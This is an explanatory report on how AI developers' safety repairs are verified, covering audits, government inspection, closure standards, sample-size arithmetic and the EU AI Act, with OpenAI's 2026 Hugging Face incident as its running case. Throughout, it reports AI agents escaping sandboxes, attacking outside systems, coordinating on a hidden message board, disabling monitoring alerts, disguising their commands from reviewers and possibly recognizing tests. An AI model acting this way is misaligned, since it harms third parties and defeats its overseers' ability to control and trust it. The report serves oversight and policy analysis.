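# Government inspection and private auditing of AI safety compliance

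## What has to be verified, and who could do it

Verifying AI safety remediation means checking that an AI developer has corrected a known safety problem and that the correction works. Remediation is the corrective work, which may change a model, the computer systems around it or the way the company's staff make decisions. Closure is the formal decision that a required piece of remediation is complete. The verifier, who does the checking, may be a public official, a private firm or a nonprofit, but is often only the developer itself. The developers at issue, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), outsiders examine these systems less rigorously than they examine consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

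The question became urgent in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction) reached outside systems without authorization while their developers were testing or training them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and other incidents came to light afterwards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges attacks on code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These allegations are unproven. OpenAI responded, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit singles out one company over a challenge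 that every major AI lab has identified. If that is right, someone needs to check repairs at the other major labs too.

### From finding to closure

Suppose a developer tests its agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no internet connection, and someone discovers a way out. The finding may come from the developer's own staff, an outside tester, a government body or a victim. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies whose testing before release turned up safety issues that developers then addressed.

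A finding becomes binding only when someone with authority makes it a requirement or the developer promises to act on it. The wording of the requirement matters because a developer can satisfy "close this route" by changing one network setting, whereas "prevent agents from leaving the sandbox" requires much more and is much harder to check.

The developer then does the work, which leaves evidence such as changed code, network logs, a rewritten testing policy, and the results of a new attempt to break out. The verifier examines this evidence and may gather more, for instance by interviewing engineers or trying the old escape route. If the evidence falls short, the item goes back to the developer. Otherwise, someone closes the item, though not necessarily the verifier. For example, an auditor might report that the barrier works while a regulator or judge decides whether the developer has met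 its obligation.

Verification also has to be repeated, because AI systems change after they are checked. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), described a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides on release. The cycle continues after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it and as users change their behavior. They want every finding to come with the conditions under which it is valid, and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. In the sandbox example, a finding would apply only to the model tested, because a barrier that contained last spring's agents may not contain more capable ones.

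### Audits, inspections and evaluations

Writers use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, for example, describes evaluators as people who audit systems for the companies that create them. But the terms are worth separating, because a developer can undergo many evaluations without an audit.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, typically by giving it questions or scenarios and analyzing its responses. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include measuring the organizations that run the models. They use "verification" for the narrower task of confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is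 accurate or that it meets a standard. An audit may use evaluations as part of its evidence. Brundage and colleagues concede that auditing cannot be effective without meaningful safety standards to audit against and strong incentives to comply with them.

A third-party audit is a check by a private body other than the developer. A government inspection is a check by public officials who have legal powers of access or enforcement. Auditors and inspectors can read the same logs and question the same engineers, but their options differ if the developer refuses to cooperate. An inspector can invoke the law, while a private auditor without legal backing can only report the refusal or withdraw. Testing that depends on the developer's agreement is therefore not inspection in this sense, even when civil servants carry it out.

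### Documents, controls and behavior

A verifier checking the sandbox repair could read the developer's policy, test the barrier or test the model. The repair can pass any one of these checks and fail the other two.

Reading documents takes fewer resources than any other form of verification. It can confirm that a policy now requires isolated sandboxes and that staff have followed the procedure, but not that the sandboxes keep anything in. Some *safety frameworks*, the documents in which developers publish how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, promise outside review of procedures or of safeguards, but not both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded these documents partly on their commitments to auditing, as they stood in December 2025. Anthropic had promised roughly annual third-party reviews but confined them to "procedural compliance, not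 substantive outcomes," so its reviewers could have confirmed that staff followed the rules without learning whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI had promised outside validation of its security controls and outside stress tests of its safeguards, but no audit of whether it followed its own framework. The highest mark for external review, 90%, went to G42, an Emirati company that had committed both to annual compliance audits and to seeking outside experts' advice on its safeguards.

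Controls are the technical and organizational measures that are supposed to prevent harm, such as a network block, an alarm, or an employee who answers the alarm at night. A verifier has to check a control by trying it. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A verifier who had confirmed only that a monitoring system existed would have passed that system despite this weakness.

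Testing behavior means finding out whether the model still looks for a way out, and the results are hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that evaluation results rarely reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, added that each step from a single model to a system, and then to many agents acting together, introduces new sources of variation. The model may also recognize the test and behave well for its duration, a worry that OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has voiced publicly. The tests still have some value, and Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. But a model's good behavior in a repeat test is weaker grounds for closing an item than a barrier that held against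 a capable attacker.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of checking one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. They recommend examining the company as well as its models, partly because a model can cause harm before the public uses it. The Hugging Face intrusion is an example, since the agents were running on experimental models inside OpenAI's research environment.

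### Where the duty to fix comes from

A developer's duty to fix a problem can come from a statute, a regulator's order, a court order or settlement, or its own voluntary pledge.

Statutes bind AI developers now, but mostly in general terms. California's suit rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, and neither specifies how to isolate a test environment. Laws written for AI are more specific. The European Union's AI Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers engage outside evaluators, NPR reported. California adopted standards for private verifiers and a registry of evaluators in September 2026, and Illinois will require audits from 2028. None of these provisions currently requires a developer to have an outsider confirm that a repair works.

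Compliance with a regulator's order is comparatively easy to verify, because the order can name the company, the defect and a deadline. A subpoena is weaker in that it compels a company to hand over information but not to fix anything. California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with his office.

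Bonta went to court to get the repairs themselves. In his complaint, he asks for abatement, an order to remove a public nuisance, and for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. He seeks remedies including monitoring systems and secure testing environments, along with penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). Florida had already asked a court in June for an injunction against OpenAI in a case about the safety of ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*), and Boone counts at least eight states with suits over harm from the chatbot. None of these suits creates a duty to fix anything until a judge grants an order or the parties settle. The terms of that order or settlement would then determine what a verifier has to check.

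The repairs OpenAI has announced since July are voluntary pledges. The company said it was putting more robust controls on its agents, testing them in "more isolated" environments and spending significantly more on the ability to intervene when a model misbehaves. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also signed the White House Accord, a voluntary document in which they agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Such pledges set no penalty for failure, but they can still matter legally. Bonta argues that OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards were deceptive, and California law prohibits fraudulent business practices. If the court agrees, a developer that announces a repair it has not made could be liable for the announcement. But this theory would create the most legal risk for companies that make specific promises, which gives their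 lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

### Who could do the checking

The simplest arrangement is self-certification, in which the developer declares its own repair complete. Its advantage is that the company's engineers know the system and already have access to all of it. Brundage and colleagues object that developers do not fully understand the risks of what they build, and that a company in a hurry to release a model has reason to press its safety staff for a narrow review or an early sign-off. An incident at OpenAI illustrates the first problem. According to the complaint, the company has said that it learned it had lost control of its agents in July only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

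A developer can instead hire a private auditor of its own choosing. Anthropic announced an arrangement of this kind with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. OpenAI followed in November with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The auditor brings an outside view, but the developer has a large say in the terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of the research teams. The assignments also go beyond confirming that known problems have been fixed. Apollo, for instance, will study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.

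Under a third arrangement, the auditor is private but the state helps choose it. The state may license auditors and let the developer pick among them, or a regulator or court may appoint a reviewer for a particular company. California has chosen a form of licensing, in which the state designates private auditors, called independent verification organizations, as competent and independent.

The last possibility is a government inspector, who needs no invitation from the developer and has the force of law. But inspectors who understand the systems are hard to find. Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and agility for the work. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other organizations that already assess AI companies or could expect to, so they have a stake in who does the work, though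 that does not make their doubt unreasonable. They regard auditing as a complement to regulation, not a replacement for it. The arrangements can also overlap in practice, since an inspector may accept a licensed auditor's report rather than repeat the tests, and the auditor may have relied on logs that the developer selected.

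## When a safety fix counts as complete

A developer can call a safety fix complete when it has promised the fix, installed it, tested it, shown that it works, or shown that it keeps working. Months may pass between meeting the lowest of these standards and the highest.

The repair to the leaking sandbox is promised once the developer has announced what it will change. It is installed when the change is running on every machine that needs it, which a verifier can confirm by reading the configuration. It is tested when someone has tried the old way out and failed. To show that it is effective, testers have to check whether it achieves the purpose of the requirement, not just whether it fixes the reported fault. They look for other ways out, using agents as capable as the ones that will work in the sandbox. The repair is shown to last when it still holds after months of use and after changes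 to the model and the software around it.

Not every repair needs all five. A verifier can stop at "installed" if the fault is a missing paragraph in a policy, but a barrier around agents that can break into other companies needs all of them.

Developers' announcements often fail to distinguish between the lower standards. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published on August 26, OpenAI listed its repairs under the repeated heading "Changes made." One entry is a rule that high-risk model code must run inside isolated virtual machines. Others describe tools that OpenAI "is developing," including one to halt evaluations across the company. A reader who relied on the heading would count unfinished tools as installed controls. On testing, OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running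 in July. That is useful evidence, but it concerns an attack the system's builders already knew about.

Evidence that a repair lasts is less common. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, describes one kind, regression testing. The company reruns jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) found in earlier rounds of testing to check that its defenses still stop them. Passing these tests shows that earlier repairs still work, but only against jailbreaks the company has already found.

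### Design and operation

Financial auditors assess a control's design and its operation separately. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch the problem when competent people operate it as intended. It has operated effectively if it worked that way throughout a stated period. Auditors who examine service companies, such as cloud providers, issue two types of report. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often six or twelve months.

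OpenAI's new alarm system shows what each check would involve. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated monitors watch models that use tools during training and testing. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

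An auditor reviewing the design would ask whether the monitors cover every relevant run and whether the person paged at night has the power to stop one. To review the operation, the auditor would sample alerts from the past quarter and check when the page went out, when someone made a decision, and whether the activity stopped.

An episode before the breach shows how the two reviews can reach different conclusions. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using a software server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. A design review might well have passed the alarm because it had worked, but an auditor who checked how people responded to the alert would have found the failure.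 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that the company missed or did not act on.

Operating evidence takes time to accumulate, and a control against rare events may go months without being triggered. Auditors can stage drills to produce evidence in the meantime. They can do less about the pace of change, since a developer may run several new models in the same sandbox within one twelve-month audit period.

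### How two regulators close an item

Older regulators have had to decide which standard is high enough, and they have not all chosen the same one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends a company a warning letter when it believes the company has committed significant violations, for instance in how it manufactures a drug. The agency's practice, according to its *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2024), is to give firms a chance to correct the problem voluntarily before it starts an enforcement action. The firm replies with a plan for correcting the problem. Makers of generic drugs can then meet with FDA six months after their reply to get preliminary feedback on whether the planned corrections are adequate, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs professionals.

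According to FDA's *About Warning and Close-Out Letters*, the agency issues a close-out letter only after a company has corrected the violations in its warning letter and FDA has verified the corrections, usually through a follow-up inspection. A company's statement that it has acted or will act is not enough. If a violation cannot be corrected, FDA never issues a close-out letter. The office that sent the warning letter also decides whether the corrections are sufficient to close it.

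FDA uses later inspections, rather than a waiting period, to check whether the correction lasts. If an inspector finds new violations, the agency may take enforcement action without further notice.

Examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, record a deficient practice at a bank as a "matter requiring attention." OCC guidance has long distinguished between verifying that the bank has carried out the corrective action and validating that the action is effective and sustainable. Examiners close the matter as corrected only after doing both. If the bank has made the change but has not yet had time to demonstrate sustained performance, they can mark the matter "pending validation."

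The FDA's approach gives a company a clear endpoint but risks closing an item too early. The OCC's approach guards against a repair that works for only one visit, but it leaves items open for a long time. Frontier developers could fairly object that they would retire a model before they could prove a year of sustained performance. A regulator could meet most of that objection by attaching the item to the sandbox or the alarm system, which outlasts any one model, and requiring new tests whenever a more capable model arrives. An intermediate status like "pending validation" would also let a developer resume work under stated limits before the item is closed.

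The public can follow the FDA's process more easily than the OCC's, because the FDA publishes its warning letters. Bank examination findings are confidential, so outsiders can't check the OCC's decision to close one.

### How many clean runs are enough

Some developers fix a safety problem by retraining the model to stop a harmful behavior, instead of changing the barriers around it. A verifier then runs the model many times to see whether the behavior comes back. If it never does, the verifier can calculate how often it might still occur.

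Suppose the model misbehaves with the same unknown probability *p* in every run, and no run affects another. The probability of *n* clean runs in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%, so it solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

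The formula can be applied to a result from September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off. AISI reported that in 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested harmful action against systems outside its assignment.

Suppose OpenAI retrains the model and a verifier repeats the test 20 times without a failure. If the retraining had changed nothing, a clean set of 20 would occur only about once in a thousand attempts, so the verifier can be confident that the behavior has become rarer. But the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9% (the shortcut, which is less accurate for small *n*, gives 15%), so the model might still misbehave in about one run out of seven. To lower the bound to 1%, the verifier needs about 300 clean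 runs, and a single failure among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

Even a 1% failure rate may be too high when a developer runs agents in bulk. At that rate, ten thousand agents would produce about a hundred failures, and the experiments that led to the Hugging Face breach involved tens of thousands of agents, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Ruling out a rate above one in ten thousand takes some 30,000 runs without a failure, which is feasible for a short automated test but not for one in which each agent works for days.

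### Where the arithmetic misleads

The formula assumes that runs are independent, and the Hugging Face agents' runs were not. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. One agent set up the board on the evening of July 8. Within a few hours more than 50 had joined, and by the afternoon of July 11 about 700 were taking part in the attack. Once one agent had found a technique, hundreds could use it, so a verifier testing such agents might see a long series of clean runs and then, without warning, a mass failure.

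The design of the test can also make runs dependent. If a verifier runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model does the same thing every time in a given scenario, the 300 runs provide only 30 independent observations. The upper bound is then around 10%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would give.

A fix may also work only on the test used to check it. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation its agents had been taking in July. OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, went for those targets in 56% of tests when it ran without production safeguards. Astra never did. (On Astra's launch page, OpenAI gives 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra on what appears to be a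 similar test.) Readers would need the number of runs to calculate an upper bound on how often Astra would go for such targets.

Astra's results on other tests were less favorable. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as Sol, an improvement but still far from zero. AISI's 29.2% came from another setting. OpenAI's training may have removed the behavior that most resembled the July incident more thoroughly than the underlying tendency. The tests differ too much to prove this, since an objectionable act during ordinary coding differs from an attack and AISI used a pre-release version. But they do show why a verifier should want scenarios that the developer's training team has never seen.

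The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents also became more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked. A retest of short, solvable tasks would therefore have looked reassuring even if nothing had been fixed.

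The remaining difficulty is that a model may recognize the test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models, among them Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5, would sabotage safety research while playing a research assistant inside an AI company. It also examined the models' ability to tell an evaluation from real use and their tendency to do so. The difference matters because a model may be able to spot a test without giving any sign that it has. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model, that awareness of being evaluated limits what its alignment results show.

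If a model can recognize the test, more runs do not limit how much it might misbehave elsewhere. Even 3,000 clean runs put a tight bound on its misbehavior only in tests it can recognize. A verifier also has to look for evidence from real use, such as the alarm system's records.

### OpenAI's repairs, July to October 2026

The first repair in the Hugging Face case came before the breach. Agents in an evaluation had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, the server that OpenAI's sandboxes fetched software packages from, and their activity knocked it offline late on July 4. OpenAI's responders investigated the next day. They rebuilt the server, removed a password-like credential the agents had been sharing, blocked the paths the agents had exploited and restricted the requests agents could send. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed.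 Evaluations resumed on July 7.

Agents reached the public internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the repair. OpenAI says they used a separate, previously unknown vulnerability, so the responders may have fully fixed the reported fault. The repair was installed and lightly tested, but three blocked attempts are compatible with an escape rate as high as 63%. That rate could also change, because the agents were looking for new routes. The incident response leaders had also not understood the significance of the message board, and agents soon built another one.

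OpenAI decided on this restart internally. It made its first public disclosure on July 21, long after the repair had failed and eight days after the agents' last recorded actions against Hugging Face. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says in its technical report that its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19 and that it informed Hugging Face the next day.

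OpenAI then brought in outsiders. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's findings and identify improvements. Wijk and Cotra of METR, together with Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August, reading the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. OpenAI had planned on two days but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

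Their detailed review established much of what the public knows about the agents' behavior. But it did not check the fix, because OpenAI's planned remediation and the company's own investigation were outside its scope. The reviewers also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under review had successfully disguised some of their commands as different ones. This happened only on a small scale, but it should worry any verifier who works from logs.

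Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused work in its research clusters in which models could run code or use tools with internet access. While the review was under way, it went through the paused work item by item and let some of it resume under new controls. It also stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI announced these steps in a post on August 18 and said that its largest planned training run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence about the models' behavior and its own safeguards. The post describes the new controls in some detail, including monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. It doesn't include results from attempts to break through the controls or set a measurable threshold for ending the hold.

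OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and disclosed this four days later in *Path to Astra*. It justified the restart by saying that the new safety and security requirements had been "put in place," which under the five standards means installed. The same post reports the test in which Astra left the forbidden targets alone, but that is evidence about one model's behavior, not about whether the training environment could contain a model that behaved worse. OpenAI had said in its technical report that the repairs were subject to review by its Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own safety leaders, and by a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI calls the committee's oversight independent, but the committee belongs to the organization whose work it reviews.

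Twenty-three days after the restart, on September 20, a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI had written in August that technical controls kept high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or indirectly. If this run counted as a high-risk workload, the control was missing or misconfigured in at least one place. Checking the actual machines should catch this kind of fault.

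OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, and gathered better evidence. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on October 1. It says it found no internet route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors." This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones that its monitors would detect.

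The company again made the decision itself. It did not announce the restart until October 23, so for three weeks nobody outside could have questioned its grounds. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. The FDA would not close a warning letter on a company's unverified claim that it had fixed the problem. The assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November could supply some of the missing evidence, since ITPro reports that METR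 will examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run.

### A closure record

The US nuclear weapons and research complex has used a simple form to keep such decisions honest. A 1995 US Department of Energy (DOE) standard for the reviews that precede the start or restart of a nuclear facility describes this closure form, which is used for each finding. The form lists the actions and dates the contractor originally proposed next to what it did. It also includes the reasons for considering the item closed, an explanation of how the attached documents support that conclusion, and the signatures of the facility's managers.

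The standard separates "prestart" findings, which must be corrected before the facility starts, from "post-start" findings, which can wait until it is running. DOE had to approve the contractor's plan for correcting any prestart finding from the department's own review. For a post-start finding, the contractor had to describe the risk until the correction was made and justify starting without it. An AI developer that wants to resume training also has to decide whether each open item must be fixed first or can wait.

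A record for the Artifactory repair might look like the one below. The entries are invented, and the dates assume a repair made in early March.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | No agent in a research sandbox can use the package server to reach the internet or to communicate with other agents, by any route. Prestart. |
| Owner | The head of research infrastructure, who cannot close the item. |
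| Evidence | Server configuration, compared with the approved plan; 60 days of network logs, stored where agents cannot alter them; every alert in that period and what staff did about it. |
| Tester | A team that did not build the repair, using some scenarios written by an outside organization. |
| Result | Installed March 3. No escapes in 300 runs, each in a different scenario (95% upper bound: 1%). Attackers with free choice of method found one further route, which the owner closed and the testers retried. Effective; not yet shown to last. |
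| Recheck | June 1, or immediately if a more capable model enters the sandbox, the server software changes, or an agent gets out by any route. |

If OpenAI had filled in such a record on July 6 and written the requirement as "block the paths the agents exploited," it could have closed the item that day, with three failed attempts as evidence. If the first line had included "by any route," the item would have stayed open.

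## How government inspection works

A closure record protects outsiders only if one of them can demand to see it and check whether it is accurate. For frontier AI, the legal power to do this exists mainly in the European Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has held this power since August 2, 2026 and exercises it through its AI Office.

### What the Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document their models (Article 53), and those based outside the EU to appoint a representative there (Article 54). Developers of models with "systemic risk," roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure (Article 55). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers for enforcing these duties, each stronger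 than the last.

The weakest of the Commission's inspection powers is the power to request information. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation a developer has to keep and anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must give its reasons and a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission could use this power to ask OpenAI for the configuration of its repaired package server and any test results, but OpenAI would have written or selected the documents it received.

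Article 92 lets the AI Office examine a model for itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the EU's member states. It can do so to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Its evaluators can ask for the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which helps keep test scenarios secret so that the developer cannot train its model to pass them.

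The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It may pick them through a public call, from a standing list or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but does not choose one.

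Articles 91 to 93 do not let the Commission enter a developer's offices or question its staff. The Commission can inspect the premises of large online platforms, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Article 92 also provides for evaluations of models, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a flaw in a server next to their sandbox. It is unclear whether such a server counts as infrastructure that "hosts" the model, and a developer with something to hide would have reason to argue that it does not.

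The Commission's strongest power is in Article 93, which lets it request corrective measures. A developer that ignores a request can face a fine. The Commission can ask a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The power to request compliance does not cover Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. Before the Commission can require a developer to mitigate a systemic risk, an Article 92 evaluation, not just answers to a questionnaire, must raise "serious and substantiated concern." Oddly, Article 93 sets no such condition for a recall, although any measure must be "necessary and appropriate" and a court would presumably expect strong evidence for one so drastic.

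As a gentler alternative, a developer can offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This closes the matter on a promise of repair, the lowest of the five standards, although a binding commitment has more legal force than a promise in a blog post. The July regulation allows the Commission to reopen closed proceedings if the measures turn out to be ineffective, the developer breaks its commitments, the original information was misleading, or the risk changes significantly. Neither Article 93 nor the regulation requires anyone to check the repair afterwards, so the Commission would have to write follow-up checks into the commitments or learn of a failure some other way.

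### What the Commission has used

By early December 2026, four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had used only the first of them on the summer's incidents.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler adds that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Drawing on speeches by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

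OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. Anthropic's case concerned models that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests. On November 6, the Commission sent both companies further questions about the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that these asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The last question is the closest the Commission has come to asking whether the companies fixed the problem.

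Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, partly because the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said the Act requires very capable models to be tested by outside experts, a stronger reading than the one NPR reported. The code of practice that both companies have signed calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions.

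The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December, or possibly January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Some press reports had already overstated those requests by calling them an investigation.

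The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has also tested frontier models. It gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). It had access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after the launch, Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reports in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra*. These tests appear to depend on cooperation, since Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the AI Office had the power to demand it.

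The Commission has also drawn attention to its strongest power without using it. On September 11, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). An open letter from three civil society groups, joined by researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urges EU leaders to take every step from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about themselves, Uuk reports.

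### Whether the law covers a test that goes wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Commission has no authority over these incidents. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains. Several lawyers think the exemption covers the incidents in the summer.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official said the Act does not apply during testing but begins to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This would let the Commission investigate a breach, but it is a poor basis for checking the repair. If the Act applies only while an agent is outside its sandbox, it would stop applying once the agent is back in the repaired one, and the Commission would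 have to wait for the next escape to find out whether the repair had worked.

A better argument rests on Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks that may come from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. Bloomberg's sources describe a similar theory, that the incidents were a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that reading, the duty applies continuously, and the Commission could ask about the sandbox at any time. But the Commission would have to explain why the research exemption does not override Article 55, and no court has ruled on that question.

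### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK's AISI is part of a government department, but no statute gives it power over developers. It cannot demand access to a model, order a developer to fix it or delay its launch. The same is true of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that develops technical standards. Both depend on agreements with developers.

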